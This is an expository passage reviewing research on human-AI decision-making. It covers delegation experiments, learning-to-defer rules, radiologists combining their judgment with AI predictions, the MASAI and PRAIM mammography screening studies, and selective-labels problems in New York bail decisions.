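Her reliance loss of 6 is the number of correct answers she could gain by using the AI at the right rate if she also chose perfectly when to use it. A manager shouldn't treat it as a forecast of what encouragement alone would achieve. If she used the AI in 20 disagreements but still chose them at random, she would get only 80 right. Her reliance loss would fall to zero, but her discrimination loss would double to 10.

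Something similar seems to have happened when Fügener and colleagues gave people advice. Using the published averages, we can roughly estimate how many points people lost, compared with perfect delegation, by delegating too few images and by delegating the wrong ones. People without advice delegated 13 of the 100 images. If those had all been images that only the AI gets right, they would have scored about 85%. So they lost about 5 points by delegating too little and 10 by delegating the wrong images. People with advice delegated 34 images, more than enough to cover all 18 that only the AI gets right, but they still scored 13 points below perfect delegation.

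This benchmark overstates how well people could do, because it requires knowing in advance which answers will be right. Guo and colleagues face the same difficulty with real data, since almost every case is unique. They calculate an upper limit for R by treating the recorded outcomes as knowable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even a perfect chooser would have gained very little from people's answers, so the experiment was unlikely to find a combination that beat the AI alone. In another, Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations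 of its answers didn't help, and the researchers suspected that the explanations made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did use the AI's answers slightly too often, but that nearly all the loss in performance came from using them on the wrong questions.

### Generalising from a few answers

A person who uses a language model also has to guess what it is good at, usually after seeing only a few of its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people make this guess the human generalisation function. It takes a question, the model's answer to it and a second question, and gives the person's estimate of how likely the model is to answer the second one correctly.

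Their example shows how a better model can produce worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 40 arithmetic questions and 30 of each kind of calculus, and gets 80% of calculus questions right herself. She sees that the first model can't do calculus, so she gives it only the arithmetic and gets 40 + 48 = 88 correct answers in total. She sees the second model do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, gives it every question, and gets 70. If she had known its weakness, she could have done the single-variable questions herself and got 94.

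Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 responses to measure how people generalise. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict people's beliefs, and used it to compare how well eight language models matched people's expectations.

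The score rewards confidence on questions that a model answers correctly and doubt on questions that it gets wrong, and it gives more weight to doubt when mistakes are more serious. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right. When users would insist on 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, slightly below Alpaca, a much smaller model that scored 0.392.

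This is weaker evidence than the calculus example might suggest. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost exactly the average chance of failure that people assign to the questions a model gets wrong. The result therefore means that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of success on the questions it missed, and Alpaca about 61% on those it missed. The score also adjusts for each model's number of errors, so GPT-4's score doesn't improve when it makes fewer. If GPT-4 missed 20 questions out of 100 and Alpaca missed 60, people would have only about a third as much misplaced confidence in GPT-4 overall.

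These models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. People's habits may have changed less. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to the choices people made than to the ones GPT-4o made.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how impressions of an AI carry over from one task to another. They had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Its accuracy was fixed for each task, and people could accept its output or act on their own. For every 10 points higher that people estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, they revised their estimates in the right direction,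 but only about half as much as probability theory requires. Their decisions to delegate depended mainly on these estimates, so someone impressed by the AI's work on grammar would be more willing to let it plan a trip.

### People with AI against the better of the two

The image experiment is one of many in which people with an AI did worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The difference is in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Where the AI alone did better than the person alone, the combination did worse than the AI on average, but it outperformed the person where the person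 was the better of the two.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, uses AI agents to find and analyse new studies of generative AI. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with generative AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 lower than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). So the gap remains with newer technology, in a set of studies that barely overlaps with the earlier analysis.

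Comparing a combination with the better of the human or the AI alone is a little harsh, because experimenters pick the winner after seeing both scores and will sometimes pick whichever scored higher by luck. Such studies also cover many ways of working together, and the results varied widely. Combinations did better when people and the AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. That is encouraging for delegation, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory and doesn't establish cause. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

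### Whether feedback helps

In 2021, Fügener and colleagues tested whether feedback improves people's choices about which images to delegate. Half of the 289 participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after every image. The feedback made almost no difference. People who received it delegated 12.4% of images and got 54.4% right, compared with 12.0% and 53.4% without it. But both groups were far less accurate than the 2018 participants, and about half of the people in the 2021 experiment delegated 1% of images or fewer, although the AI got 77% right. Some of them may not have been trying very hard, so the experiment is a weak test of feedback.

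A newer experiment found that feedback had a large effect on how far people followed a language model's advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or did each half the time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no better at resisting the always-wrong assistant than the always-right one.

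The two results are compatible. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues had to learn whether an assistant was generally reliable, and a few correct answers are enough to distinguish an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong. The people classifying images already knew the AI's overall accuracy but needed to learn which images they would get wrong themselves, and seeing the answer to one image may not help much with the next.

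Feedback about people's own thinking may also change how often they use an AI without making them better at judging when their answers are right. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people in which such feedback reduced how much they left to a language model. In a later test without help, people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well in every group. A typical person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% of the time, both in the group that got the feedback and in the group that had no AI.

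Another approach is to tell people how certain the AI is about each image. The AI used this information successfully when it did the delegating, and it can help people distinguish between images they would otherwise group together. Taudien, Fuegener and colleagues tested this with 560 people, who saw the AI's certainty scores, the correct answers, both or neither. The researchers found that providing both could improve people's delegation and their combined accuracy with the AI. People still have to judge their own chances of being right, but a low score can help them avoid handing over an image that the AI is likely to get wrong.

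## X-rays and mammograms: letting software decide which cases need a doctor

People are poor judges of which images they will get wrong, so a hospital might let software choose which cases to pass to a doctor. Computer scientists call training software to make this choice "learning to defer", a term that goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (2017).

### The deferral rule

Let x be everything the software observes about a case, such as the pixels of an X-ray. To get as many cases right as possible, the software should defer if

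Pr(the person is right | x) > max_y Pr(y is the right answer | x).

The right-hand side is the software's chance of being right if it gives the most likely answer. The claims clerk made the same comparison, but here the software makes it, using its own categories. The rule counts every error equally and ignores the time a person spends on a case, but a hospital can adjust the comparison to weigh some errors more heavily and account for that time.

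Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out how to train software to follow this rule. For each past case, the designer needs the inputs, the right answer and the expert's answer. The software has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer", and the outputs are probabilities that add up to 1. The training loss for a case is

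−log p(right answer) − log p(defer) if the expert was right, and
−log p(right answer) if the expert was wrong.

So training always rewards the software for raising the probability of the right answer, but rewards it for raising the probability of "defer" only on cases like those the expert gets right. Suppose 70% of the patients whose X-rays look a certain way have pneumonia, and a radiologist reads 80% of these X-rays correctly. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the outputs for "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "defer" will be proportional to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, which works out to 39%, 17% and 44%. Because "defer" is the largest, the X-ray goes to the radiologist, as the rule requires.

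Few hospitals have an expert's answer for every past case, and few can rely on a single expert with unlimited time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later methods for choosing among several experts, controlling how much work each receives, and handling missing expert answers.

### Why the software's confidence is not enough

A simpler system, like the image classifier in the previous section, passes on every case in which the software's confidence falls below a cutoff. But a cutoff ignores the left-hand side of the rule, the person's chance of being right. Suppose the software can distinguish four kinds of X-ray and a hospital has 100 of each:

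| Kind of X-ray | Software right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98 | 96 |
| Blurred | 65 | 60 |
| Faint shadow | 70 | 85 |
| Signs of earlier surgery | 80 | 93 |

The software alone gets 313 of the 400 X-rays right, and the radiologist alone gets 334. Under the deferral rule, the radiologist reads the X-rays with faint shadows and those of surgery patients, and together they get 341 right. A confidence cutoff sends the radiologist the blurred X-rays first, although the radiologist is even worse at those than the software. The best cutoff gets 336 right and requires the radiologist to read 300 X-rays instead of 200. Cutoffs work better when people do well on many of the cases where the software has low confidence, as they did with the photographs.

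### What the software cannot see

The rule uses the person's average accuracy over cases that look the same to the software, so it can fail to account for cases where the person does better because of information the software lacks. Suppose 100 X-rays look identical to the software, which reads 80 correctly, while the radiologist reads 76 correctly. The rule assigns all 100 to the software. But 30 of these patients have useful information in their notes, and the radiologist reads 27 of their X-rays correctly, while the software reads 15 correctly. If she read only those 30 and the software read the other 70, together they would get 27 + 65 = 92 right.

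The software can't pick out the 30 cases because only the notes distinguish them. The hospital could give the software the notes, or let someone who has read them choose, though that person might choose badly. If the hospital does neither, it will also stop learning how well radiologists do on such X-rays, because radiologists will no longer see any.

### Radiologists with and without AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether radiologists have useful information of this kind and whether they make good use of an AI's predictions. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI was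 CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and it did not use the clinical history.

For each possible finding, the radiologists estimated its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results are for two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the AI's predictions. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings let the researchers see how each radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray changed.

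Given one patient with a finding and one without, the AI assigned the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time, outperforming 78% of the radiologists on this measure. A statistically ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have reached 88%. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their diagnoses were no better on average and took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

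The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' answers when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and made the answers worse when its predictions were uncertain. More information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment incorrectly.

### Two mistakes in combining opinions

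Agarwal and colleagues describe how the radiologists updated with the formula

log(final odds) = b × log(LR) + d × log(own odds).

The radiologist's own odds are the odds she gives the finding before seeing the AI's prediction. LR is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply those odds. For someone who updates correctly, b and d are both 1, and LR includes only what the AI adds to her own reading. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion. In that version, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

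Suppose 20% of patients have a finding, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts this patient's probability at 40%. The AI also gives 40%, because of the same shadow, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 40%. But if she treats the AI's estimate as a separate opinion, its likelihood ratio is (0.4/0.6)/(0.2/0.8) = 2.67, and with the estimated weights she moves up to 47%. If the AI instead gives 5%, because of something she missed, she should drop to 12%, but with the same weights she drops only to 32%.

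This explains why uncertain predictions did harm. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them. In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent moves the estimate in the wrong direction, and there the AI's predictions increased the average error by 0.042, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. In another 25.1%, it moves the estimate in the right direction and not too far, and the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, it moves the estimate in the right direction but possibly too far, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by their shares of readings, these effects nearly cancel.

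Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this model in advance and chose it from three candidates because it fitted best. The finding that the AI helped in some cases and hurt in others comes directly from the experiment, so it doesn't depend on the model.

### Radiologists next to the AI

For each level of the AI's prediction, a hospital can let the AI decide, ask a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or ask one who does. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which option costs least, counting errors and $10 per patient for a radiologist's time. They estimated from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding.

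For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more of the uncertain cases, up to about 51% of all cases, but in most of these they should not see the AI's prediction. The AI alone usually does even better in cases where its prediction would improve the radiologist's answer, and its uncertain predictions tend to mislead radiologists. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, they should see it in many more cases, so better training could change the recommendation.

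The calculation considers one finding at a time, but a radiologist who still has to check the same X-ray for a broken rib saves little time when the software rules out an opacity. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits cases where the treating doctor has one particular finding in mind. CheXpert is also an old model, and a better one would presumably handle more cases without a radiologist.

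### A panel's opinion as the right answer

In this experiment, "error" means disagreement with a panel of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai hospital in New York. The specialists estimated the probability of each finding, and the researchers counted it as present if the average was above 50%. They relied on a panel because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Where a test exists, doctors order it mostly for patients whose X-rays already worry them, which is another case of the selective labels problem.

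If the panel is sometimes wrong, small differences in accuracy measured against it mean little. Suppose the AI agrees with the panel on 90 X-rays out of 100 and a radiologist agrees on 88, but the panel is wrong on 6. If the AI shares all six of the panel's errors and the radiologist shares none, the radiologist is right on 94 and the AI on 84. If it is the other way round, the AI is right on 96 and the radiologist on 82.

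Agarwal and colleagues' main results held up under several other definitions of the right answer, including one based on the other participants' opinions and one limited to X-rays on which the panel clearly leaned one way. This is good evidence that a few borderline cases don't drive the results, but these checks can't detect an error that radiologists in general share. Such an error would most affect the finding that clinical history helps. The panel also read the history, so if a note about a cough leads every radiologist to the same wrong conclusion, participants who saw the note will match the panel and score better.

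### Designing the split from one curve

Sending a radiologist only the hard cases also changes how common disease is among the X-rays she reads. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show disease, and the software settles the 600 clearest, 5 of which show disease. The radiologist reads the remaining 400, of which 95 show disease, so the rate is 24% instead of 10%. If she doesn't adjust, she will miss too many diseased patients, and her past accuracy will be a poor guide to her accuracy on these cases.

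Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a way to allow for this without testing every possible arrangement. Let x now be the AI's probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", adjusted so that "yes" is right in 70% of the cases where x is 0.7. The designer measures V(x), the share of cases that people get right when they are told x. The AI alone gets max(x, 1 − x) right, so it should decide whenever

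max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

The AI should decide if x is 0.95 and people who see this are right 90% of the time, but people should decide if x is 0.6 and they are right 75% of the time. The curve V already includes the effects of people's biases and any drop in effort, so the designer doesn't have to model either. The designer can also combine V with how often the AI gives each value of x to predict how well other arrangements would work, such as giving people cases without showing them the AI's prediction.

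They tested the method on fact-checking, with online participants and GPT-4o judging whether statements were true. After measuring V, they estimated the accuracy of five arrangements before testing them, and every estimate was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing its prediction. Hiding the prediction worked about equally well. People tried less hard when they saw a confident prediction, as the theory of the dozing employee suggests, but not enough to make hiding it worthwhile.

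In both fact-checking and radiology, dividing the cases between people and the AI captured nearly all the benefit, and showing people the AI's opinion added little. The reasons may differ. The fact-checkers gave the AI's opinion about the right weight but were overconfident in their own information, whereas the radiologists seemed to give it too little weight.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on x, however the AI arrived at it. This assumption fails if the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. If their opinions always coincide, a person who hears "50%" about a truly uncertain case will be right half the time, but she will always be right if "50%" covers a mixture of cases about which both are certain. In the fact-checking experiment, the correlation between people's and the AI's assessments was only 0.13 to 0.20 after accounting for whether the statement was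 true. Assessments by radiologists and software reading the same X-ray overlap much more, so a hospital should test the method's predictions before relying on them.

Agarwal and colleagues could also use V to estimate the effect of a better AI without recruiting anyone new. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, greatly reduces the share of statements that people should handle. The best split is then negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

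### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

Breast cancer screening has gone further than chest X-ray reading in letting software sort real patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In the MASAI trial, AI software gave each scan a risk score. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the hospitals delegated only the decision about whether a second reader was needed.

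The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, reported these results:

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
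| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 |
| In situ | 68 | 45 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings and had 29% more cancers detected per woman screened (95% interval 9% to 51%). About the same number of women were recalled and found not to have cancer, 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the results. But it changed both the number of readers and the marks on the scans, so it can't show how much each contributed. A hospital that copied the sorting but left out the marks might not find the extra cancers.

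A radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for years. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published these results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers narrowly succeeded in showing that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, which was their goal, but they did not show that it was lower.

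For a health service short of radiologists, that is enough to justify the handover, because the software saves so many readings.

### PRAIM: radiologists choose when to use the AI

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on PRAIM, a larger study without random assignment that covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal, and it raised an alert if a radiologist judged a scan normal that it had rated highly suspicious. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each could choose whether to use the AI for that scan. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used it. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software.

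The radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose. Some read the normal-tagged scans with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. The two groups of women were therefore not comparable, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan. They adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read the scan:

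| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the difference in cancers found and reverses the difference in recalls. The tags can't explain the higher unadjusted recall rate, because the AI group had more scans tagged normal. Presumably the radiologists who recall more women also used the AI more often. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. But the 95% interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a bias more than half the size of the reported 17.6% gain in detection. MASAI is the better evidence that AI support finds more cancers, and PRAIM makes it more believable that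 the gain carries over to other hospitals and software.

PRAIM also estimates what would happen if no radiologist read the scans that the AI tagged as normal. Readings would fall by 57%. Compared with the control group, recalls would be 15% lower and cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher. Radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged as normal in the AI group, so leaving these scans unread seems to miss very few of the cancers radiologists would find.

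That count of cancers in normal-tagged scans may be too low, because the tag could have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on normal-tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 normal-tagged scans. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group's normal-tagged scans. The numbers are small and the radiologists differed, so the gap could be due to chance. Even 36 would be few compared with the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, but before a hospital stops having radiologists read normal-tagged scans, it should count the cancers that later appear in women whose scans were tagged normal.

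### Cancers that appear later, or never

Overdiagnosis means finding tumours that would never have caused harm, which leads to unnecessary surgery and worry. The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. In PRAIM, after adjustment, in situ cancers account for 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The MASAI figures look better, since only 23 of the 76 extra cancers were in situ, and about half of those were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous.

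MASAI's interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The remaining 65 might have turned up at the next screening, or years later, or never. The difference of 11 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 33 fewer interval cancers to 17 more.

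Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, so finding harmless tumours also raises it. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the AI group had still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. Most of the rise could therefore have occurred without preventing any interval cancers, although this assumption is extreme and the many small invasive cancers among the 76 make it unlikely.

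Measured sensitivity also depends on how long researchers follow patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a British study of 115,973 old mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. Sensitivity was 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan and 54.1% for Google's AI. Both figures are far below the Swedish ones, partly because they describe one reader instead of a whole screening process, and probably because longer follow-up reveals more cancers. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers on the original scans, but nobody had acted on those flags, so the study can't show how many of these cancers further tests would have found. When 12 sites ran the software on new patients' scans, without letting it affect the patients' care, its cutoffs needed adjusting because the new scans differed from the old ones.

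Surgeons usually remove tumours once they are found, so researchers can't check whether a particular one was harmless and can only compare groups. If AI support mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, the standard group's total number of cancers should catch up at later screenings. If many of the extra tumours are harmless, the gap should persist, provided that the standard group doesn't switch to AI. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out over two to three years how many of those women develop cancer.

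## Bail in New York: outcomes seen only for people released

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. Defendants who wait in jail are often there because they can't pay the bail the judge set. The judge's decision depends largely on a forecast of whether the defendant would return to court if released. The court can check that forecast only for defendants who are released, because a person in jail has no chance to miss a hearing.

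Lakkaraju and colleagues described this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model tries to predict. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Banks have the same problem because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A designer can easily count an algorithm's errors on the people judges released, but not on the people they detained, and the algorithm would have to release some of those detained people to improve on the judges.

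### How much the data leave open

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 700 people, 105 of whom fail to return to court. An algorithm would also release 700, but it would detain 100 of the people she released and release 100 of those she detained. Of the 100 it would detain, 40 failed to return, so its total would be 65 failures plus any among the 100 people it would newly release. The records don't show how many of those 100 would have failed to return, because the judge detained them.

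| Newly released people who fail | Failures under the algorithm | Failures under the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 105 |
| 10 | 75 | 105 |
| 40 | 105 | 105 |
| 50 | 115 | 105 |
| 100 | 165 | 105 |

The algorithm does better than the judge only if fewer than 40 of the newly released people fail. Based on the data alone, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the algorithm's failure rate could be anywhere from 9.3% to 23.6%. The judge's rate of 15% falls within that range. More cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

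Because the algorithm and the judge each release 700 people, every additional failure the algorithm avoids also means one fewer needless detention. The ranking is therefore the same however a court weighs a missed hearing against a needless stay in jail. If the algorithm released more people than the judge, the court would have to decide how to weigh these harms before comparing the two.

One way to fill the gap is to assume that these 100 defendants would fail as often as released people with similar records. If that rate is 10%, the forecast for the algorithm is 75 failures, 29% fewer than the judge's. But the judge saw the defendants in court and detained them. Perhaps some had just lost their homes, or a relative shook her head when the lawyer said the defendant would be staying with her. If half of the 100 would have failed, the algorithm's true total would be 115. The better the judge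 is at using such information to spot who will fail, the more misleading the forecast becomes, because the people she detains differ more from those she releases with the same record.

### Lenient and strict judges

Some judges release many more people than others, and the court's schedule largely determines which judge hears a case. Among cases in the same courtroom, shift, weekday, month and year, the assignment of judges seems to be random. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) checked this in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* by comparing the recorded characteristics of defendants seen by lenient and strict judges.

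This luck creates a natural experiment. For example, a lenient judge might release 800 of 1,000 people, 136 of whom fail, while a strict judge with a similar caseload releases 700, 105 of whom fail. The algorithm could then pick 100 of the lenient judge's 800 to detain. If 50 of those 100 had failed, 86 failures would remain among the other 700 people, 19 fewer than the strict judge's. The lenient judge released all 700, so their outcomes are known.

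However, the lenient judge had already detained 200 people, perhaps on good side information, so the algorithm never had to decide about them. The 86 failures result from the lenient judge's decisions followed by the algorithm's, and the algorithm alone might do worse. Researchers also can't use this method to predict what would happen if a court released more people than its most lenient judges do. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the method relies on cases where human decision-makers disagree. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, researchers can't observe what such defendants do when released.

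### The estimated gains from an algorithm

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this comparison on New York City arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. Of about 1.46 million arrests, 758,027 led to a decision about release. The algorithm predicted whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court, using facts available to the judge at the hearing, such as the current charge and criminal record. It used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

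Judges released about half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released failed to appear. This finding relies only on observed outcomes, because it concerns people who were released. The extra people whom strict judges detained came from all levels of predicted risk, not just from the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. This suggests that strict judges did not simply tolerate less risk. If the algorithm had chosen whom to detain, the same reduction in failures to appear would have taken only about half as many extra detentions.

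The best-known estimates are for the city as a whole. Ranking all defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime, which here mainly means failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These estimates are weaker evidence than the comparison of strict and lenient judges, because the algorithm would release people whom judges had detained, and the researchers had to estimate the detained people's outcomes from those of released people with similar records. If judges detained people for good reasons that the records don't show, the estimated gains are too large.

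Kleinberg and colleagues found some evidence that this side information does little good. They trained a second model to predict judges' decisions from the recorded facts. Releasing the people it predicted judges would release gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. When judges departed from their usual practice, they seem to have added more noise than useful information. Grove and Meehl suspected the same of clinicians who weigh ordinary facts inconsistently.

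A judge may also have aims that the algorithm ignores. For example, if she cares more about violent crime than about missed hearings, she may release a defendant who is likely to miss a hearing but unlikely to be violent. Kleinberg and colleagues call the resulting error omitted-payoff bias. When they repeated the analysis with other outcomes, the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime. They also found that an algorithm could do this while reducing racial disparities in jailing. These checks cover only aims whose outcomes appear in the records.

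If the estimates are right, most overrides of such an algorithm would do harm, and courts should allow few of them. The case for restricting overrides is strongest when a judge wants to release someone with a very high predicted risk, because enough judges have done this for researchers to see the results. It is weakest when a judge wants to detain someone whom nearly every other judge would also detain.

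### A test for prediction mistakes

Comparing all the judges with one algorithm requires three assumptions, according to *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2024): the judges share the same aims, those aims don't depend on the defendant's characteristics, and no judge has better side information than another. Rambachan relaxes all three by testing, for each judge separately, whether any combination of aims and side information could explain that judge's decisions.

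Without further assumptions, a judge's decisions can always be explained without concluding that she made a mistake. She may dislike jailing people with a certain kind of record, or everyone she detained may have been certain to flee. Rambachan therefore adds assumptions that limit both explanations.

Lenient judges' releases help estimate how many of the people a strict judge detained would have failed. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants of the same age group, race and predicted risk, and 7 fail. Lenient judges release 90 of another 100 such defendants, and 14 fail. The 10 they detain could all fail or all return if released, so between 14 and 24 of the 100 would fail if judges released everyone. Since chance determined which judge each defendant faced, the same range applies to the strict judge's 100. Seven of those failures are already known, so between 7 and 17 of the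 30 people she detained would have failed, or 23% to 57%. Without the lenient judges, the range would be 0% to 100%.

The other limit is that only certain recorded facts, such as age and race, may affect how much a judge minds detaining someone. Other facts can matter only because they affect the risk that the person misses a hearing. If a missed hearing is c times as bad as a needless detention, the judge should release people whose risk is below 1/(1 + c) and detain those above it. This cutoff can differ by age and race, but it must be the same for everyone who shares an age group and race.

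Now suppose that, within one such group, 45% of the people she released with long records failed, while at most 30% of those she detained with short records would have failed. Her cutoff would have to be at least 45% to explain the releases and at most 30% to explain the detentions. Side information can't explain this, because however well she sorted people within each kind of record, she should have released only people below the cutoff and detained only people above it. Rambachan calls such a contradiction a systematic prediction mistake.

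Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who together heard 243,118. Too few defendants had identical records to compare, since even reducing each recorded fact to yes or no left 134,062 categories with about four cases each. The researchers therefore trained a model on people other judges had released and used it to sort defendants into ten levels of predicted risk.

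At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. The true share may be higher, because the test counts judges as mistaken only when no side information could excuse their decisions. These judges erred by underreacting to risk, treating defendants with very low and very high predicted risk too much alike.

The finding held when the researchers varied which facts could affect a judge's aims, from none to race combined with either age or a felony charge. But an unrecorded fact could distort the test's result if it raised both a defendant's risk and the harm of detention. Rambachan and Ludwig mention family circumstances as a possible example. A single mother with no childcare may be more likely to miss a hearing, and jailing her would also do more harm. A judge who knew the risk and released such mothers anyway would seem to have misjudged it.

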